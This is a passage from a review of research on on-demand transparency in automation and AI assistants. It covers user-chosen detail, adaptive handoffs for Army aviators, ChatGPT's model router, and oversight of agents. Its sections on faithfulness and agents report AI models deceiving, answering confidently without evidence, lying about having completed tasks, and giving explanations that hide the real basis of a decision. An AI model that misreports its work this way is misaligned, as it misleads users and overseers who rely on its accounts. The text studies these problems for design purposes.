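Tatasciore and colleagues had good reasons to expect that letting users choose the transparency level would help. People tend to avoid mental effort, and often accept a machine's advice even when the evidence against it is on the screen. Theories of attention hold that people look at information and think about it more deeply when they expect it to be worth the effort. Someone who asks for detail presumably expects that, so they should study it more thoroughly than someone who gets it on every mission, and should catch more mistakes.

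One problem was that many participants hardly used the choice. Across the two experiments, 33 of the 161 participants never selected high transparency and 16 always did, so nearly a third in effect used one of the fixed levels.

The others may not have known when they needed more information. Asking for it on difficult missions is reasonable, but a mission can look easy when the aid has made a mistake. If the advice seems right, the user has little reason to open the graph that would show the mistake. People are also poor judges of their own performance and workload, which Tatasciore and colleagues suggest may have led participants to ask for high transparency too rarely.

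The researchers do not conclude that it did. Participants chose high transparency more often on missions they found hard, where they would probably have made more mistakes anyway. A simple comparison of missions with and without the extra detail would therefore make the detail look less useful than it was.

A rough calculation gives the theory slight support. If choosing had no benefit of its own, and high transparency raised the hit rate from 88 to 92 percent whenever it was on, using it on 39 percent of missions would give a hit rate of 89.6 percent. The actual rate was 91 percent, so students may have chosen fairly well or read the details more carefully. But the gap is less than one mission in 50, which is far too small to rely on.

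Practice may also matter. In the second experiment, fixed high transparency was no better than fixed low transparency in people's first block, but in their last block it led to higher hit rates, a higher d′ and faster decisions. People seem to need time to learn to use the graphs, and someone who opens them on two missions in five gets less practice. Experts might choose differently from these students, who were still improving when the experiment ended.

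The effort of choosing is a less likely explanation. It may have added to workload in the first experiment, but in the second, choice did not significantly increase workload or decision time.

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of each mission's difficulty, perhaps based on how well they have handled similar missions without help. The user would still decide, as with the prompts in Montgomery's plant experiment. The estimate would have to reflect the chance of bad advice as well as difficulty, or it would leave out the same risk that users overlook.

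### Hiding the advice until the user asks

In the vehicle experiments, the advice appeared whether or not the user asked for the reasons behind it. In an older experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) let people decide whether to see any advice at all. They wanted to stop people from accepting an AI's suggestions without thinking, and they borrowed an idea from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses make doctors reason before they settle on a diagnosis.

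Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how much carbohydrate each would save and how close its flavour was. It identified the right ingredient to remove 75 percent of the time. The experimenters tried three ways to make people think first:

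- **On demand:** the suggestion and explanation stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
- **Update:** participants made their own decision, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** participants had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

The experimenters compared these with two ordinary displays that showed the suggestion and explanation at once, one of which added a confidence estimate when the AI was unsure. They also included a condition with no AI.

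| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Shown at once | Three "think first" designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

People caught many more of the AI's mistakes when they had to ask for its suggestion, wait for it, or answer before seeing it. They still got far fewer of those questions right than people working without AI, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, the share of correct answers when the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 percent. So the designs seem to have made people reject more good suggestions as well as more bad ones. They are worthwhile only if following a bad suggestion does more harm than rejecting a good one.

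This is weak evidence for information on demand in particular. Most of the reported results combine the three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them. The on-demand button hid the suggestion as well as the explanation, so any benefit may have come from thinking about the meal before seeing an answer rather than from choosing when to read the reasons. This could help explain why choice did not improve error detection in the vehicle experiments, where participants could not keep the advice hidden while they decided.

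The "think first" designs also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, participants with a higher need for cognition found the best replacement 11 percent of the time with these designs and 2 percent with the ordinary displays. For the others, the figures were 6 and 3 percent, which was not a significant difference. If the same applies to explanations on request, the people who most need help questioning an AI may benefit least.

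### Army aviators and a display that showed its workload estimates

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory on how much an adaptive automation system should show and whether it should ask before it changes who does a task. The participants were 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flying hours. In a desktop simulation, they had to respond to warning lights, retune a radio when they heard their callsign, keep a drifting circle on a target and manage the fuel in two tanks, all at once.

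The controller did not measure the aviators' workload, because the researchers considered physiological signals too noisy to rely on. It estimated workload from the tasks instead:

1. Before the experiment, the researchers used an Army modelling program called IMPRINT to score 192 combinations of task states according to how much their demands would interfere with each other.
2. During the simulation, the controller used the score for whatever combination was in progress. It kept track of the previous ten seconds and, because the scenario followed a script, could also project five seconds ahead.
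3. If the estimate crossed an upper threshold, the controller selected the task whose automation was likely to relieve the aviator most. If it crossed a lower threshold, the controller selected a task to give back.

With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoffs, the controller made the handoff without the aviator's consent. The transparent display had a panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds and let the aviator adjust some of the controller's decision-making. The opaque display had only the switches. Each aviator spent ten minutes with each combination of display and handoff.

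The averages in Vogl and colleagues' report point in the opposite direction from their conclusion that the transparent display increased workload and made the aviators worse at multitasking and at monitoring the warning lights. They had expected the display to help, since an operator who can see what the system is doing should need to check it less. They explain the harm they report by saying that the panel was one more thing to scan and interpret in an already busy cockpit. This is believable, especially as the panel also gave aviators settings to adjust.

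| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| NASA-TLX workload rating | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Questions about understanding, 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Questions about what comes next, 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
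| Share of gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

In Vogl and colleagues' study, the aviators had better multitasking and warning-light scores with the transparent display. Their own workload ratings, pupil size and heart rhythm did not differ significantly between the displays. The researchers reversed the signs of the multitasking and warning-light scores so that higher numbers would mean a higher workload. This report restores the signs, so higher scores mean better performance.

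The main statistical test combined ten measures and found a significant difference between the displays (p = 0.002). This kind of test can show that two conditions differ, but only the individual measures show in which direction. Unless the report mislabelled its averages, the researchers seem to have misread the direction of their most important results. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that transparency raises workload.

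The situation awareness results have a similar problem. According to the report, the opaque display improved both understanding and the ability to foresee what came next. The averages support the claim about understanding, with a clear advantage for the opaque display with forced handoffs and a small one with voluntary handoffs. But aviators answered questions about what came next much better with the transparent display. One possible reason is that the panel showed how close the estimated workload was to a threshold, so they could see a change coming.

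### The benefits of voluntary handoffs

The evidence on handoffs is more consistent. Aviators understood the situation considerably better when they controlled the handoffs themselves, whichever display they had. One question was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, though, and people can probably answer that more easily if they pressed the switches. Montgomery's students also made the fewest mode errors when they did all the switching. The aviators did much better on the radio task with voluntary handoffs, scoring 62 and 77 with the two displays, compared with 48 and 41 with forced handoffs.

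Aviators scored lower on questions about the current state of the display when handoffs were voluntary (0.51 and 0.60, compared with 0.62 and 0.66), a drawback that the report's conclusions omit. Considering each suggestion may have taken some of their attention away from the instruments.

Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handoffs improved trust. Their main evidence is that aviators spent less time looking at tasks the automation was doing when handoffs were voluntary. The combined test was significant, but when the measures were tested separately, only the fuel task showed a significant difference. Questionnaire ratings of trust did not differ significantly.

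Looking less at an automated task suggests trust, but the automation was designed to perform each task only about as well as a novice, so an aviator who stopped watching could have missed its mistakes. The experiment didn't measure how well aviators caught those mistakes, so it can't show whether their trust was better calibrated or just higher. It also compared having the final say with having no say. An aviator who could veto a change, or reverse it afterwards, might have gained many of the same benefits.

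### Is detail on demand the answer for pilots?

Vogl and colleagues recommend an opaque display with voluntary handoffs for demanding flying. They would keep transparency for training and quieter periods, or let pilots call it up on demand. Their experiment didn't test the on-demand option, because the transparency panel was either present or absent for a whole session. Recommending it therefore assumes that pilots would get the panel's benefits without the drawbacks of having it there all the time.

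The vehicle experiments give some reason to doubt that letting users choose helps. Being able to call up detail whenever they liked made participants no more accurate than having it all the time, and a fifth of them never asked for it. They had up to 30 seconds for each decision and no other tasks. A pilot flying low in poor visibility has less time to ask for detail, and the consequences of not asking could be worse.

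Details on demand would also suit some kinds of information better than others. An aviator can wait for a quiet moment to find out why the controller automated the radio two minutes ago. But a warning that the controller is about to hand back the fuel task is useful only before the handover, when the aviator has no reason to ask for it. It would make more sense to always show the current mode and any imminent change, and to show the reasoning when the aviator presses a button. Nobody has tested that arrangement against the transparent display in this simulation.

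There is some other support for explaining the system during training. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked students to steer a simulated ship clear of another, using an aid that was right about seven times in eight. In one experiment, they explained in the instructions that the aid took account of the collision rules at sea. Students followed its advice more often and steered more safely than those in an earlier study. In another experiment, they showed half of the students how confident the aid was in each recommendation, which made no difference.

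That result is encouraging for explanations given before the work starts, which take no attention away from the task. But the aid in the earlier study ignored the collision rules, so the gain may have come partly from the change in its advice. Pharmer and colleagues also describe a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that greater transparency brought a large average gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed. Given that evidence, the Army experiment is not a strong reason to hide information from pilots by default.

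### User choice against system choice

No published experiment appears to compare user-chosen with system-set transparency. When Tatasciore and colleagues published their results in June 2025, they knew of only one earlier study of user-chosen transparency, by Vered and colleagues. Experiments on system-set transparency have usually compared it with fixed levels, as Akash and colleagues did in their simulated search for gunmen.

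*Adjust for Trust* (2025) also didn't compare its adaptive system with one that let users open explanations when they wanted. Its system showed a supporting explanation only when the user's trust was 4 or lower on a ten-point scale, to stop people from dismissing good advice. The comparison groups either always saw the explanation or received no such help.

| Experiment | Could users choose when to see detail? | Could the system choose? | Main comparison |
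|---|---|---|---|
| Vered and colleagues | Yes | No | Fixed sequence |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Yes | No | Fixed low and fixed high |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Yes, along with the advice | No | Everything shown at once |
| Vogl and colleagues | No | No | Panel always or never shown |
| Akash and colleagues | No | Yes | Three fixed levels |
| *Adjust for Trust* | No | Yes | Always shown, or no intervention |

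*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) comes close to testing whether it matters if the user or the system opens an explanation. It describes a tutoring program for students who tended not to engage with its explanations. The researchers compared the original program with a version that showed an explanation with each hint. But if a student tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds, the new version also displayed a message urging them to keep reading, so any difference between the versions could come from that message. The new version also gave these students every explanation, without assessing when they needed one.

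*Less or More* (2025), which studied explanations on very small screens, found that people preferred explanations that were always visible to ones that appeared and disappeared automatically. The researchers partly attributed this to poor timing, and suggested that the system show explanations when it has probably made a mistake or the user seems confused. The study doesn't show that people would do better if they chose when to see explanations.

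The most direct argument for system control is theoretical. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which explanations can help people decide but also use up their limited mental capacity. In its simulations, a system that adjusted transparency to the person's current mental state did better than systems that always showed the maximum or always showed the minimum. The simulated system was given that state, whereas a real one would have to estimate it. The comparison also didn't include a system that let people ask for more explanation when they wanted it.

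A fair trial would compare users who choose the level of detail with users whose level is chosen by a system, giving both groups the same task, advice and available levels. Two more groups would make the results easier to interpret. One would see full detail all the time, because user choice has so far failed to outperform it. The other would receive the sequence of levels that someone else had chosen or been given, as in the brain-wave experiments, to show whether the timing of the detail mattered or only the amount.

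## Explanation on demand in language-model assistants and agents

Assistants built on language models, such as ChatGPT, raise both questions. A model can answer immediately or reason for minutes first, and the screen can show only the answer or also the reasoning, sources and instructions behind it. Somebody has to decide how much work the model does and how much the user sees. The company that runs the assistant pays for the computing, so it has an interest in these decisions that users may not share.

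### The router that chose how long to think

In August 2025, OpenAI gave software most of the control over how long ChatGPT reasons. Users had previously chosen from a list of models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes the replacement as a fast model for most questions, a slower one that reasons at length, and a router that chooses between them. The router's choice depends on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the tools needed and any request from the user, such as "think hard about this". According to OpenAI's guide for people using ChatGPT at work, the aim was that users wouldn't need to choose the "right" model.

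This is adaptive automation triggered mainly by the task rather than the user's workload. Paying users could still select the reasoning model, so their version was mixed initiative. OpenAI also kept training the router on how often answers were correct, which answers users preferred and when they switched models. Users who overrode the router therefore helped to retrain it, but only if they noticed that an answer had needed more thought.

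The router broke for part of its first day. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. A user who got a poor answer couldn't easily tell whether the model was bad at the task or the router had picked the wrong model. Altman promised to adjust the router, show which model was answering and make it easier to turn on reasoning manually.

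Within a week, users could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again* (2025) quotes a post in which Altman said he expected most people to want Auto. But The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that some users suspected OpenAI of using the router to steer costly requests to cheaper models. Manual choice was also limited, because ChatGPT forced users onto a smaller model after 3,000 "Thinking" messages in a week.

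Some evidence also favoured the router. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites Altman's figures that use of reasoning models rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. Plus subscribers had evidently used reasoning little when they had to select it, much as a fifth of the participants in the vehicle experiments never asked for more detail. But the figures don't show that the extra reasoning gave people better answers, or that they thought it worth the wait.

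In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper paid plan. They could still select a reasoning model by hand, and Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the standard chat. The title of Gizmodo's article, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, gives a different reason. Both may be true, since a fast model costs less to run and responds sooner.

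The change also ended a kind of switching that was easier to justify without waiting for the user's consent, because someone in distress may be unable to choose a model. In September 2025, OpenAI had begun testing a system that could send individual messages in sensitive or emotional conversations to another model. Willison quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but this is little help to people who don't know that a switch can happen. The Decoder reports that OpenAI justified ending this switching for free users by saying that its newer default model scored better on safety tests.

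OpenAI also changed the models and the usage limits when it introduced the router, so we can't tell from users' complaints how they would have felt about automatic switching alone.

### Who decides what in ChatGPT now

By October 2026, ChatGPT divided these decisions feature by feature. The arrangements below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

| What can vary | Who decides |
|---|---|
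| How hard the model reasons in a chat | The user, from options that include "Instant" and "Extra High" |
| Which version of GPT-6 answers in an ordinary chat | OpenAI, according to the user's plan |
| Whether the answer is text, a diagram or an interactive tool | The system |
| What a "dot", an agent that keeps working between chats, may do on its own | The user, beforehand |
| When a dot sends the user a text message with news | The system |
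| How closely to examine what each agent did on a finished task | The user, by opening the task |
| The next message in a coding session | The system may suggest one, but the user has to accept and send it |

The automatic choice of format is the nearest equivalent to the menus that rearranged themselves. It will probably disorient people less, because they haven't learned a layout for a new answer. GPT-6 can also start answering while it is still reasoning and add findings later. This shortens the wait, but someone who acts on the early part of an answer may miss a later correction.

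### Finding mistakes in a model's reasoning

Many assistants can display a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before answering. It is often a long block of text. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether people find more mistakes when they can move through the reasoning at their own pace.

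Their 125 participants, all university students, each checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems, saying whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. One group saw plain text. The others had buttons for moving back and forth through the same reasoning, shown as separate steps of text, lines of simple code or a diagram.

| | Plain text | Steps | Code | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
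| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Wrong step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences in time were not significant in pairwise comparisons. The paper reports identical overall test results for all three measures, which looks like a copying error, so the pairwise comparisons are more reliable.

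Students' accuracy in judging whether solutions were correct is less impressive than it seems, because nine of the ten solutions contained a mistake. A student who called every one wrong would have scored 90 percent, more than any group did. Finding the wrong step is a better test, because it takes more than general suspicion. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment measured correct rejections much better than hits, in the terms used for the drone studies, and provides very little evidence about whether the displays would make people reject good reasoning.

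It also can't show that control over the pace made the difference. The interactive displays put the problem beside the solution, summarised the key facts and gave each quantity its own colour. A static page with these features might have worked as well.

### Reasoning that doesn't reflect what the model did

Opening a model's chain of reasoning can show why it gave an answer only if the model really reached the answer that way, a property researchers call faithfulness. The experiment with mathematics problems couldn't test faithfulness, because the students were checking solutions that researchers had deliberately put mistakes in.

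One of the problems asks for the area of a bathroom with ten 6-inch tiles along its width and twenty along its length. The room is 5 feet by 10 feet, so the answer is 50 square feet. A model that had memorised the answer could still write out those steps. That would hardly matter here, because the steps prove the answer and a reader can check each one.

Whether the steps show the real reason for an answer matters much more when they can't prove the answer. Suppose an assistant ranks job applicants and cites experience as the reason for its first choice, when the applicant's address actually made the difference. Every statement on the screen may be true and sensible, but a manager who opens every step will feel more confident in a biased ranking. A clearer display could make this worse by making the false explanation easier to follow.

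Language models sometimes misdescribe their own work. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still answered confidently 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. In conversations representative of ordinary use, OpenAI found deception in 4.8 percent of o3's responses and 2.1 percent of GPT-5's when it was reasoning. According to OpenAI, training that rewards success can also teach a model to lie about having completed a task, or to sound too sure of an uncertain answer.

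These figures are for models from 2025, and they don't directly measure whether displayed reasoning matches what happened inside the model. They do show that a model's description of its work is not a reliable record. The manager could learn more by changing the applicant's address, running the ranking again and seeing whether the order changes. That takes more effort than opening a panel, and it works only if the manager thinks to test the address.

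### Sources that few people open

Links to sources let people check an answer without relying on the model's explanation of it, provided that they follow the links. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. An assistant that searched the web helped them. Each person had to question it at least four times and cite at least four sources. The researchers compared four ways of showing the sources:

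- a collapsed list that the user had to open,
- a card that popped up when the user pointed at a citation,
- a full list at the end of each answer,
- a sidebar with a card next to each citation.

On average, the assistant gave each person about 26 citations. People opened a source to read it 4.5 times with the collapsed list, 2.6 times with the sidebar, 2.2 times with the list at the end and 1.2 times with the pop-up cards. Essays in all four groups contained about 5.5 citations each. People with pop-up cards must therefore have cited most of their sources without opening them, having read at most a title and a short extract.

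People opened the most sources with the display that hid them most thoroughly. He and Liu suggest that expanding the list commits people to reading. The other displays may also have reduced the need to open sources by showing extracts more readily. The display did not significantly affect how much people trusted the assistant or how transparent they found it, so designers can't rely on users' ratings to judge whether anyone is checking the sources.

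The sidebar had an advantage when there were many citations but seemed to be a drawback when there were few. As the number rose, essays written with the sidebar scored better for critical thinking relative to those written with the collapsed list. This is only a hint that constant visibility helps most when there is a lot to keep track of, because a language model scored the essays and the number of citations depended partly on what people asked.

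Some explanations may be short enough to show to everyone. Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2026), in *I don't know anything about laptops!*, had 251 people discuss a new laptop with a chatbot that followed a fixed script. Some versions only made recommendations, such as 8 to 16 gigabytes of RAM, while others added a sentence on what RAM does. Novices found the versions with explanations more helpful and felt they had learned more. Experts' ratings didn't differ significantly between versions, so Schott and colleagues recommend one version for everybody instead of a system that adapts to the user's knowledge. They measured opinions, not whether people chose suitable laptops. An expert can also read one extra sentence in a couple of seconds, so the recommendation may not apply to a page of reasoning.

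### Instructions that users can't see

An assistant's answers also depend on its system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that takes precedence over the user's requests. Most companies keep these prompts confidential and tell the model not to reveal them, so their users can't find out what the prompt says by asking the assistant.

Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, surveyed 109 people, most of whom used AI at least weekly. About 12 percent hadn't known that system prompts existed, so they couldn't have thought to ask for one. About 89 percent wanted some transparency about system prompts, at least in certain situations. Of those who answered a question about timing, 59.8 percent wanted information at first use, 54.6 percent when the system changed, and 54.6 percent on demand in the settings.

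People could pick several moments and chose 3.4 on average, so they didn't treat automatic disclosure and disclosure on request as alternatives. The amount they wanted also varied, with the complete prompt most popular for the settings page (47 percent) and a summary most popular for the start of a new chat (39 percent). This is close to progressive disclosure, except that the system would show the first layer at set moments without waiting for a click.

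They were more cautious about control. Although 79 percent wanted some influence over the system prompt, only 8 percent wanted to edit it freely. About 20 percent preferred to set it according to their preferences, 15 percent to pick from ready-made options and 14 percent to have it adapt automatically. Some worried that they didn't know enough to write good instructions, or that others would use free editing to produce dangerous material.

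People may not use the information they say they want. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, and participants called for security and privacy information that they could open when they needed it. Yet 14 of them had chosen their assistant mainly because it was popular, and ten of those took its popularity as a sign that it was safe. Many participants found the existing information incomplete or hard to believe, which gave them some reason not to consult it.

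### When a question goes beyond the explanation

Even a truthful explanation answers only some questions, and people often draw conclusions it doesn't support without noticing. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this with a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. One chart showed how much each factor had raised or lowered an applicant's score, but not how changing a factor would affect the score. One person they interviewed saw that three factors had lowered the score and concluded that their values were too low and needed to go up.

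Showing the nine interviewees more charts didn't reliably correct such mistakes. Some used a second chart to confirm what they had wrongly read into the first. A chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate chart didn't solve the problem either, because it never explained why the original chart couldn't answer their question.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that compares each question with the chart on the screen. If the chart can't answer the question, the chatbot explains why and then shows one that can. They tested it with 316 people, who each saw one of two kinds of chart, the second of which showed how the score would change as one fact changed. Some people had only the chart and a short note, some used the full chatbot, and some used a version that explained the chart's limits but didn't offer another one. Everyone then took a ten-question test without the chatbot.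 The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Share of those six questions answered correctly | Chart only | Chatbot explains the limit | Chatbot also shows another chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of what affected the score | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Chart of how the score would change | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With the first kind of chart, users of the full chatbot also did better on the questions the chart could answer, getting 80 percent right compared with 68 percent for people with the chart alone. So they hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything.

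This is good evidence for a design in which users ask questions and the system also provides information they didn't know to ask for. It isn't evidence that people would start the conversation unprompted, because participants with a chatbot had to ask at least ten questions. They also spent about six minutes longer on the study, so some of the gain may have come from extra practice.

The design also avoids much of the faithfulness problem. The language model interpreted the question, chose a method and wrote the reply, but separate software calculated the charts directly from the credit model. Such calculations are far harder to apply to a large language model's own answers than to a small network that uses six facts about each applicant.

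### Agents that work while nobody is watching

An agent carries out a series of actions, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages, so its user has to decide what it may do as well as what it should show. OpenAI lets the user of a dot define what it may do on its own, which is like choosing a grade of authority in Miller's delegation scheme. A user might let it read email freely but require approval before it sends any. Users can also set up an automation that starts when something changes in a connected app, for example to summarise new messages in a channel. This is adaptive automation that the user has agreed to in advance, like the soldier's rule for turning on target recognition.

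Approving every action quickly becomes a burden. If a coding agent takes 60 actions to fix a bug and the user considers each one for ten seconds, the user is interrupted 60 times and spends ten minutes on approvals. If the agent asks only before the five actions that delete something or send data elsewhere, the user spends 50 seconds. People tend to stop checking an aid that they rarely see fail, so the user may also consider the five requests more carefully than the 60. But asking selectively works only if the dangerous actions fall into categories that someone thought of beforehand.

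The less often an agent asks, the more its user depends on being able to see what it did. ChatGPT's most capable chat option can run several agents in parallel, and users can follow their progress and open finished tasks to see what each one did. Collapsing the details keeps the screen readable, but users decide whether to look further based on what stays visible. If the coding agent's display shows only "edited 12 files", a user who expected three will open the list, but one who expected about a dozen won't, even if one of the files controls customers' payments. File names take up little space and could stay visible, with the changes one click away.

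If a user clicks for more detail and the agent writes that all the tests passed, that claim comes from the same model whose work the user is trying to check. The output of the program that ran the tests is much better evidence. A display that mixes the two should label which parts come from the model and which from the software that carried out its actions.
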